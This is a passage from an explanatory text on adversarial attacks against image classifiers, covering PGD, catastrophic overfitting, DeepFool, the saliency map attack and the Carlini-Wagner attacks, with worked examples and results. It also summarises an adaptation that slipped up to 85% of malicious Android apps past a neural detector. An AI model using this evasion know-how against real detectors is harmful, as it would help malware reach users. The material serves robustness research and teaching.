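| Longer PGD (100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST, 20 steps on CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, 100 steps without the extra restarts left accuracy at 91.8%, and the restarts lowered it by another 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, testing with only a single step would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten points.

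RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. The public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% there, less than two points below its 2017 score. This supports their conjecture that other gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD, at least against a network trained on PGD examples.

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the ranking now scores 73.71% at 8/255 and 93.68% on ordinary images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a much larger network on 300 million synthetic images, with ten PGD steps per image. A variant called MeanSparse at first scored 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives that figure, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% after an attack adapted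 to the variant. Outside adversarial training, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised network, but it used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, so this score is not directly comparable with 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this approach could improve with more data and larger networks. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on images attacked with AutoAttack, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. A limit of 8/255 can therefore change what some of these small images show, so a score of 100% is not a sensible goal.

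Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design and found the robust ones 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the average gap across 30 models was 8.5 points.

### When one-step training suddenly fails

Multi-step training takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have gone back to training on one-step examples. The main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training but still resists the one-step attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with identifying the problem in 2020. In one of Pan's runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%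 within one pass through the training data.

The function g shows how this is possible. One-step training evaluates the network at (0, 0), where g is 1, and at (1, 1), where g is 0.6. Both values are positive, so the classifier appears robust, but g is −0.6 at (1, −1). One-step training does not penalize functions with this shape.

Pan saved the weights every 100 batches to see what happened during the collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero, so the one-step attack no longer pointed in a useful direction. The network had learned to mask its gradients, and from then on was in effect training on ordinary images.

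Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changed more slowly than the weights and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss was almost flat in this direction, so gradient descent did little to bring the weights back.

Other recent work studies what the network learns as it collapses. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the collapse, a few abnormal adversarial examples appear on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Penalizing these examples prevented the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features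 that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern, with the one-step perturbation as the trigger. These accounts describe different symptoms and could all be true of the same collapse.

A simple remedy is to start the one-step attack from a random point. *SORA* (2026) credits Wong and colleagues with showing that this can prevent the collapse, but it does not always work. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained at 12/255 scored 0% under AutoAttack with or without a random start. A version with more noise scored 30.17%, and one that replaced the sign step with a step based on another p-norm scored 32.13%.

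Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| One-step with random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| NuAT, the best one-step method | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
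| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain one-step training avoids a score near zero here because Pan and Yao tested the version of each network that had done best on a separate set of images, and that version could come from before a collapse. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. But those methods also used averaged weights, so it is fairer to compare them with the last row. They nearly match its score in less than half the time.

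To prevent the collapse, Pan replaces the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 8 points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with this rule, compared with two of four without it. The runs with the rule had an average score of 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. Four runs are too few to show that collapse has become rare, and Pan calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 53%. The rule also works only if the averaged weights stay robust. It did not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifted too.

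## How is the smallest change found, in distance or in number of inputs?

The fast gradient sign method and its iterated forms need a preset value of ε, so an attacker who wants the smallest perturbation has to rerun them with different values. The L-BFGS attack searches for the smallest perturbation directly, but it is slow. DeepFool and the saliency map attack, both from 2015, search faster. DeepFool keeps the L2 distance small, while the saliency map attack limits the L0 distance, which is the number of inputs changed.

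### The shortest way to a flat boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard built *DeepFool* on a case that has an exact answer. A linear classifier with two classes has the score f(x) = w·x + b, and its boundary is the hyperplane (a flat surface) where f = 0. To reach it, the perturbation must satisfy

w·δ = −f(x).

The shortest perturbation that does so is parallel to w, for the same reason as in the L2 step:

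δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖².

This step moves x a distance of |f(x)|/‖w‖ to its projection on the hyperplane, which is the closest point on the hyperplane to x. For the four-input classifier, the result is the same L2 step as before, δ = −0.04w = (−0.08, 0.04, −0.04, 0.08), with length 0.126.

### Linearise, project, repeat

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current image.
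2. Treat the score as linear and project the image onto the hyperplane where this approximation is zero.
3. If the class has not changed, return to step 1 from the new image.
4. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02.

Each move is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − f(xₖ)·∇f(xₖ)/‖∇f(xₖ)‖².

When the classifier has only one input, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function crosses zero. The attacker doesn't have to choose a step size, because the moves shrink as the score approaches zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough to fool the classifier.

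The projection aims exactly at the boundary, so the loop can approach it without crossing. The extra 2% pushes the input across, and in the four-input example it changes the score from 0 to −0.008. The loop does not enforce the box constraint, so the attacker must clip the result and check that it still fools the network.

With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the current class y and every other class k. DeepFool estimates the distance to each as

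|Z_k − Z_y| / ‖∇Z_k − ∇Z_y‖

and moves towards the nearest, which need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose that the correct class leads class 2 by 1 and class 3 by 2, and that the gradients of these differences have lengths 2 and 8. The boundary with class 2 is then 0.5 away and the one with class 3 only 0.25 away, so the attack heads for class 3. It makes this choice afresh in every round. On ImageNet that takes a gradient for each of 1,000 classes, and the cleverhans library, as Papernot and colleagues describe it, lets the attacker limit how many classes to test.

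DeepFool is an untargeted attack, since it accepts whichever wrong class is nearest. It also has versions for other distances. Under L-infinity distance, each move changes every pixel by |f|/‖∇f‖₁, where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the four-input classifier, this is 0.4/6, or about 0.067. The move is the sign step with ε calculated instead of guessed.

### Why the loop can miss the true minimum

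The loop stops at the first point it finds across the boundary, and each move is the shortest from the current image, not from the original one. The function from the previous section shows what can go wrong:

g(u, v) = 1 − u − 0.2v + 0.8uv.

If u and v have no limits and the search starts at (0, 0), the first projection leads to (0.96, 0.19), where g is still 0.15, and the second to (1.08, 0.11), where g is just below zero. This perturbation has length 1.088, but the nearest point on the boundary, (0.85, −0.32), is only 0.906 from the start. The gradient at the start led the first projection to raise v when it should have lowered it, and the second undid only part of that increase.

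The smallest L2 perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) shows that DeepFool's perturbations often do neither. On a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, they could be shrunk by almost a tenth before most of them stopped working. The cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end, which would be 1 if the perturbation met the boundary at a right angle, averaged 0.89 on the small network LeNet but 0.14 on ResNet-18. The paper also proves that, for two classes, the loop reaches the boundary if the gradient near the image is never too small and doesn't change too fast, but the proof doesn't cover the angle.

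Their remedy adds a step after DeepFool reaches the boundary. The attacker computes the gradient there, keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along it, and runs DeepFool again from the resulting point. In the example with u and v, doing this once shortens the perturbation from 1.088 to 0.935, and doing it twice shortens it to 0.908. On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median L2 distance fell from 0.31 to 0.09, while the average number of gradient computations rose only from 23 to 37.

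DeepFool's perturbations on that network were therefore more than three times as long as necessary. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues score attacks out of 100 by how close their perturbations come in size to the smallest that any tested attack found. On CIFAR-10, two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3 under L2 distance, while the best attack scored 92.9.

### How DeepFool compared in 2015

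DeepFool compared well with other attacks of its time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged the results. The table gives these averages for three of their six networks, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
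| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | Not reported |

The comparison with L-BFGS is more convincing because both attacks search for a small L2 distance, and DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations in much less time.

The scoring put the sign method at a disadvantage. For each network, the team took the smallest ε that fooled 90% of the images and applied it to all of them, whereas DeepFool found a separate size for each image. Suppose ten images need an ε of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Their average is 0.055, but under this rule the sign method scores 0.09, even if it finds the best direction for every image. L2 distance also favours DeepFool, since the sign step is designed for L-infinity. When the team measured L-infinity distance on the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks,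 the sign method's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times under L2. The 90% rule still applied, so even this smaller gap is probably exaggerated.

Training on oversized perturbations also did harm. The researchers gave already trained networks five more passes of training on adversarial examples alone. With DeepFool's examples, the distance needed to fool the MNIST networks rose by about 50%, and LeNet's error on ordinary digits fell from 1% to 0.8%. With sign-method examples, LeNet's error rose to 4.4%, and some networks became easier to fool. The researchers suspected that the larger perturbations had changed some of the digits themselves, such as turning a 1 into a 7. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations before training also made the resulting network less robust, which supports their suspicion. However, they measured robustness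 with DeepFool, which may overstate the robustness of the networks trained on its examples.

### Changing as few inputs as possible

Under L0 distance, a pixel counts the same whether it changes by 0.01 or by 1, so once an attacker changes a pixel, changing it further doesn't increase the distance. In the four-input example, the score has to fall by 0.4, and the first and fourth inputs have weights of 2 and −2. Lowering the first or raising the fourth by just over 0.2 is enough. Changing only the second or third by just over 0.4 would also work. The smallest L0 distance is therefore 1, although each of these changes is larger in L2 distance than DeepFool's 0.126.

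For a linear classifier with two classes, the attacker can rank the inputs by how far each could lower the score and change them in that order. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, and Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the minimum L0 solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical attacks therefore have to approximate the minimum.

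Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, proposed a greedy approximation, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel, or 7,840 entries for an MNIST digit. Each entry is the rate at which one class's logit changes as one pixel gets brighter. The gradient of a loss combines these rates into one number per pixel, but the Jacobian keeps them separate, so the attacker can look for pixels where a change raises the logit of the target class t and lowers the others.

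The attack scores pixels in pairs. For pixels p and q, let

α = ∂Z_t/∂x_p + ∂Z_t/∂x_q,

and let β be the same sum for all the other classes' logits added together. The pair's saliency score is −αβ if α is positive and β is negative, and 0 otherwise. Few single pixels meet both conditions, but one pixel can make up for a small fault in another. In the paper's example, the first pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 5 but also raises the others slightly, at 0.1. The second lowers the others at a rate of 6 but lowers the target's too, at 0.5. Neither qualifies alone. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.55.

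The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest score.
3. Set both to 1, which is white, and remove them from the search.
4. Return to step 1 until the network predicts t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The attack never undoes a change, so it can use more pixels than necessary. Another weakness is that its score depends on the choice of logits, even when the probabilities are the same. If the four-input classifier has the logits (f, 0), the logit of class B is constant, so α is 0 for every pair and the attack cannot start. The logits (f/2, −f/2) give the same probabilities, but with them the best pair is the second and fourth inputs. Raising both to 1 changes the class, although changing one input would be enough.

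### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet network using 30,000 MNIST digits, and tried to get each digit misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, and it succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. A version that turned pixels black instead of white succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

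The targets 1 and 7 were the hardest to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were among the easiest. This may be because the main version can only add ink, and 1s and 7s have little ink.

The researchers wrote that people could not perceive the changes, but their experiment tested whether people could still read the digits. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. When more pixels were changed, they correctly named 71%. White dots on a black background are easy to see, so these results are evidence that the digits remained readable, not that people failed to notice the changes.

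### Why pairs become too expensive

An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, which a computer can score quickly. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so an ImageNet photograph has far more. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step of the attack would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations. Scoring single pixels would avoid this, but they found that it sharply reduced the success rate. They recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet picture.

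Later L0 attacks avoid the search over pairs. The σ-zero attack replaces the count of changed inputs with a smooth function that gradient descent can lower:

Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

The attack approximates the number of changed inputs with a sum, to which a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. Each step computes one gradient for all the inputs together. Gradient descent tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it when the image doesn't.

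### Inputs that are either present or absent

Changing a few inputs completely suits data with no in-between values, such as whether an Android app asks for camera access or whether a graph contains a given edge. DeepFool's changes of 0.04 and 0.08 would be meaningless here, and rounding to the nearest whole number would erase them. The saliency attack needs little adjustment because it already moves each chosen pixel to the end of its range.

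Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted it to apps from DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 Android apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. Their networks take as input a list of ones and zeros recording which features each app has, and reached up to 97% accuracy. To keep the malware working, the attack only adds features, and only through entries in the manifest, a file that lists such things as the permissions an app requests.

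In each round, the attack adds the missing feature with the largest derivative for the "harmless" class, then recomputes the derivatives. It doesn't need to consider features in pairs, because with two classes anything that raises one probability lowers the other equally. The attack got up to 85% of malicious apps past the detector. But a derivative describes only a tiny change, and adding a feature changes its value from 0 to 1, so the feature with the largest derivative isn't always the one that helps most.

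## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack work?

DeepFool and the saliency map attack take shortcuts to save time, and they often change an image more than necessary. In August 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, published three slower attacks that usually find smaller changes, one each for L2, L0 and L-infinity distance. They built the attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that had withstood the earlier attacks. All three are targeted minimum-norm attacks, and the L2 attack is the best known.

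### A penalty that stops at zero

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty approach of Szegedy and colleagues, but they put the constant c on the loss instead of the distance and chose a different loss:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·ℓ(x + δ) subject to x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 distance. The loss ℓ should be zero or less exactly when the network assigns the image to the target class t. Their preferred choice compares logits:

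ℓ(x′) = max(0, Z_m(x′) − Z_t(x′)),

where m is whichever class other than t has the highest logit. While m is ahead of t, the loss equals its lead. Once t catches up, the loss is zero and the optimiser can lower the total only by shrinking the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this a margin loss and gives the same reason for preferring it to cross-entropy.

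In the four-input example, the target is B and the loss is max(0, f). While f is positive, the total is lowest where 2δ + cw = 0, so δ = −(c/2)w. This lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.4 − 5c, which reaches zero at c = 0.08. The perturbation is then −0.04w, with length 0.126, which is DeepFool's answer before the extra 2%. The table compares this loss with cross-entropy for several values of c:

| c | Length of δ, margin loss | Score, margin loss | Length of δ, cross-entropy | Score, cross-entropy |
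|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| 0.08 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.18 |
| 0.16 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.126 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.217 | −0.29 |
| 1.60 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.539 | −1.31 |

The margin loss gives the smallest perturbation for every c from 0.08 upwards, but cross-entropy does so only at c = 0.16. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a larger c pushes the input further past the boundary.

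### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses, each with three ways of keeping the pixels valid, on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table gives the mean L2 distance of successful attacks on randomly chosen target classes, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. Here p_m is the highest probability among the classes other than the target, and softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) is a smooth version of max(0, a).

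| Loss | Tanh substitution | Clipping inside the loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy, −log p_t minus a constant | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| 2. max(0, p_m − p_t) | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| 3. softplus(p_m − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| 4. max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| 5. −log(2p_t) | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| 6. max(0, Z_m − Z_t), the margin loss | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
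| 7. softplus(Z_m − Z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The formulas given here for losses 1 and 5 are corrected versions of the paper's. In the paper, loss 1 is 1 minus the cross-entropy, so minimizing it would lower the target's probability. Loss 5 is −log(2p_t − 2), which is undefined because 2p_t − 2 is never positive. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, admits that two of the equations are wrong and says that rescaling by constants fixes them. The obvious corrections make losses 1 and 5 differ only by a constant, so the two should give nearly the same distances. Loss 1's distances were about a fifth larger, so the team can't have run exactly these corrected formulas.

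Among the four losses that always succeeded, cross-entropy was the worst, with distances about 25% larger than the margin loss's. The paper calls it the worst of all seven, but in the same table losses 2, 3 and 4 failed on between 26% and 56% of the cases. The same attack with the margin loss averages a distance of 1.76 on MNIST in the paper's main results, so the distances in this table are safe to compare only with one another.

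Losses 2, 3 and 4 use probabilities, which barely change with the pixels when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 14 higher than the target's. The target's probability is about 0.0000008, and it rises at a rate of about 0.0000008 per unit as the gap shrinks. At the boundary that rate is 0.25, about 300,000 times as high. The attacker therefore needs a very large c to change the image at all, but near the boundary the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance. Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original images and one half at the closest adversarial examples. Loss 4 needed an average c of about a million.

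Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit. The derivative of −log p_t with respect to Z_t is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when p_t is tiny, so the logarithm undoes the flattening. A better explanation, from an earlier version of the paper, is that gradient descent can keep lowering the cross-entropy by moving far away, and so finds strong but distant adversarial examples. The four-input table shows this overshoot. But loss 7 did almost as well as the margin loss, even though it also keeps falling past the boundary and, with two classes, equals cross-entropy minus log 2. A careful search for c can probably remove most of the overshoot.

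With more than two classes, cross-entropy also depends on all the other classes, whereas losses 6 and 7 depend only on the one with the highest logit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an untargeted example in which this difference makes an attack fail. A linear classifier with two inputs has the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At (0, −1) they are (1, 0, 0), so class 1 wins. Within an L2 distance of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where class 1's lead over both other classes has shrunk equally, but the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and class 1 still wins. An attack on the margin instead moves to (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and class 3 wins.

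*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that the margin loss is the sum of the targeted and untargeted cross-entropy losses. The targeted attack lowers −log p_t, and the untargeted attack lowers log p_y. When these two terms are added, the softmax denominators cancel, leaving Z_y − Z_t. This equals the margin whenever the correct class y has the largest logit of any class other than the target t.

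Cross-entropy is weak partly because of numerical errors in its gradients. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traces these errors to rounding and to numbers too small for the computer to store. A loss with a scaling factor chosen to limit the errors produced stronger attacks than either cross-entropy or the margin loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

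The attack needs the model's logits, because loss 6 becomes loss 2 if the model returns probabilities. On the page for the published code, *nn robust attacks*, Carlini (2016) tells users to leave out the softmax. The L0 attack program, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), stops with an error if the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

### Keeping the pixels valid

L-BFGS has a version that handles the box constraint itself, but most optimisers don't. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways round this.

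Projection moves the image back into the valid range after every step, as in PGD. This can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because projection changes the image between steps.

When the loss function clips the image before passing it to the network, the optimiser's own pixel values can still go outside the valid range. If a value drifts to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and small changes to the value don't change the loss. The gradient with respect to that value is then zero, so it doesn't indicate whether lowering the pixel would help.

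The third method replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable v that has no limits:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the optimiser can adjust v freely and the pixel will stay between 0 and 1. In the four-input example, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) corresponds to v = (0.203, −0.424, 0, −0.203).

A completely black pixel would need v to be minus infinity. Carlini's program for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py* (2016), avoids this by shrinking the pixel range very slightly, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another library of attacks, has a constant for the same purpose. With Carlini's setting, a black pixel starts at v = −7.6, and v has to rise to −1.47 to bring the pixel to 0.05. If each step moves v by 0.01, the program's learning rate, this takes about 600 steps. An MNIST digit is mostly black, so the substitution can slow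 the search on these images.

The tanh change of variables did no better than projection. With the margin loss, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

### The search for c

For each c, the attack lowers the total with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each input using running averages of its past gradients and their squares. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which found equally good solutions but needed far more steps. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, and 92% of the time it came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000.

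A c that is too large does no harm in the four-input example, but in a deep network it makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, and the search may then end at a poor solution. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the distances grew. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

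Carlini's L2 program looks for that value as follows:

1. Start with c = 0.001 and run up to 10,000 steps of Adam from the original image.
2. If no step produces an adversarial example, multiply c by 10 and run again.
3. After the first success, try the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked, and keep halving the interval.
4. After nine runs, return the closest adversarial example from any step of any run.

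In the four-input example, the first three runs set the constant c to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the third succeeds. Six more runs narrow the threshold for c to between 0.0789 and 0.0803. The comparison of losses used 20 runs per image instead of nine.

Gradient descent can still stop at a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner repeat the search from several random points near the original image, each no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. In the earlier version of the paper, these restarts reduced the mean distance by 12%.

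### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Rounding to the 256 levels of an image file may undo a perturbation that barely reaches the boundary. The smallest L2 perturbation in the four-input example produces the input (0.52, 0.34, 0.46, 0.48). On a scale from 0 to 255, these values round to 133, 87, 117 and 122. The score after rounding is about 0.004, so the class is A again.

Carlini and Wagner repair such cases with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time by whole levels. Here, lowering the first input from 133 to 132 brings the score to −0.004, and the class is B. The repair never failed in their experiments, and they counted an attack as successful only if the image still fooled the network after rounding. Larger perturbations seldom need the repair. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely mattered for the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1.

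### Asking for a confident mistake

The margin loss has a setting called κ (kappa), which controls how far ahead the target class must be:

ℓ(x′) = max(Z_m(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

With κ = 0, the search stops at the boundary, but with a positive κ, the loss keeps falling until t leads every other class by κ. In the four-input example with κ = 0.2, the score has to fall from 0.4 to −0.2. The smallest sufficient c rises from 0.08 to 0.12, and the perturbation grows from 0.126 to 0.19. The probability of B is then 55%.

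A confident mistake takes a larger perturbation but is more likely to transfer to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that amplified perturbations fool other networks more often, and κ lets the attacker set how confident the mistake must be. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

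κ is a difference between logits, so its effect depends on the scale of a network's logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's predicted classes, but κ = 20 then requires only the margin that κ = 0.2 required before.

### Changing fewer pixels

The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
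2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed, by multiplying its change by the gradient of the loss at the adversarial example.
3. Return the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freeze it.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the last solution.
5. When the L2 attack fails, return the last adversarial example it found.

The saliency map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and changing more as it goes. Carlini and Wagner argue that it is easier to tell which pixels a working perturbation doesn't need than to guess which ones will be useful.

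In the four-input example, the L2 attack first changes all four inputs, which contribute 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. The second and third tie for the smallest contribution, and the L0 attack freezes the second. The best perturbation of the other three has length 0.133. The third input now contributes least, and freezing it raises the length to 0.141. The first and fourth contribute equally, so the attack can freeze either one. If it freezes the fourth, it can still succeed by lowering the first by 0.2. Freezing the first as well leaves no inputs to change, so the next attempt fails and the final result has an L0 distance of 1, the minimum.

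Taken literally, the paper's formula for step 3 picks the wrong pixel. It chooses the smallest product of gradient and change, but helpful changes lower the loss, so their products are negative. The smallest product in the example, −0.16, belongs to the inputs that matter most. Carlini's L0 program ranks the pixels by absolute values instead, as in the example. It also saves time by freezing several pixels per round, up to nine when all 784 pixels of a digit have changed. Ranking the pixels by change alone, without the gradient, gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

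The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so freezing the wrong one early can make the final set of modifiable pixels larger than necessary. To choose c, the attack starts with a very small value and doubles it until the L2 search succeeds.

### Lowering the largest change

For L-infinity distance, Carlini and Wagner first tried replacing the squared length in the total with the largest change to any pixel, but gradient descent did badly. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, only the first affects the L-infinity distance. The optimiser lowers the first and may raise the second. On the next step it does the reverse, so the search goes back and forth without progress.

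The working version penalises every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·ℓ(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ).

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the search finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from there. The search ends when it can no longer get every change below τ. The paper prints δᵢ without the absolute value, which would let pixels darken without penalty.

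The smallest possible L-infinity distance in the four-input example is 0.0667. The attack lowers its threshold from 0.0718, which it can meet, to 0.0646, which it can't, so it returns a distance between 0.0667 and 0.0718. Because each step lowers the threshold by 10%, the result can be up to about 11% larger than the minimum even if every search is perfect.

### How small were the perturbations?

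Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful if it reached the target class with a perturbation of any size. All three of their attacks succeeded every time. The table gives mean distances for random target classes, with success rates below 100% in brackets.

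| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | Saliency map, better of two versions | 45 | 58 | Failed |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Iterated sign method | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | One-step sign method | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

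The one-step method's distances look better than they should because they cover only the images on which it worked. For more than half of the MNIST digits, no value of ε produced the target class. When Carlini and Wagner tested the method on the hardest target for each image, it failed on every MNIST digit and on 99% of the CIFAR-10 images.

DeepFool can't aim at a chosen class, so the fair comparison is with the Carlini and Wagner attack aimed at the easiest wrong class. That attack's mean L2 distance was 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. It also had a large advantage over the saliency map attack. Under L-infinity distance, the iterated sign method came close to the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

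The iterated sign method did better in one case, although the paper's abstract describes the new attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the iterated method's mean L-infinity distance was 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The 10% steps in τ could explain some of this difference, but not all of it.

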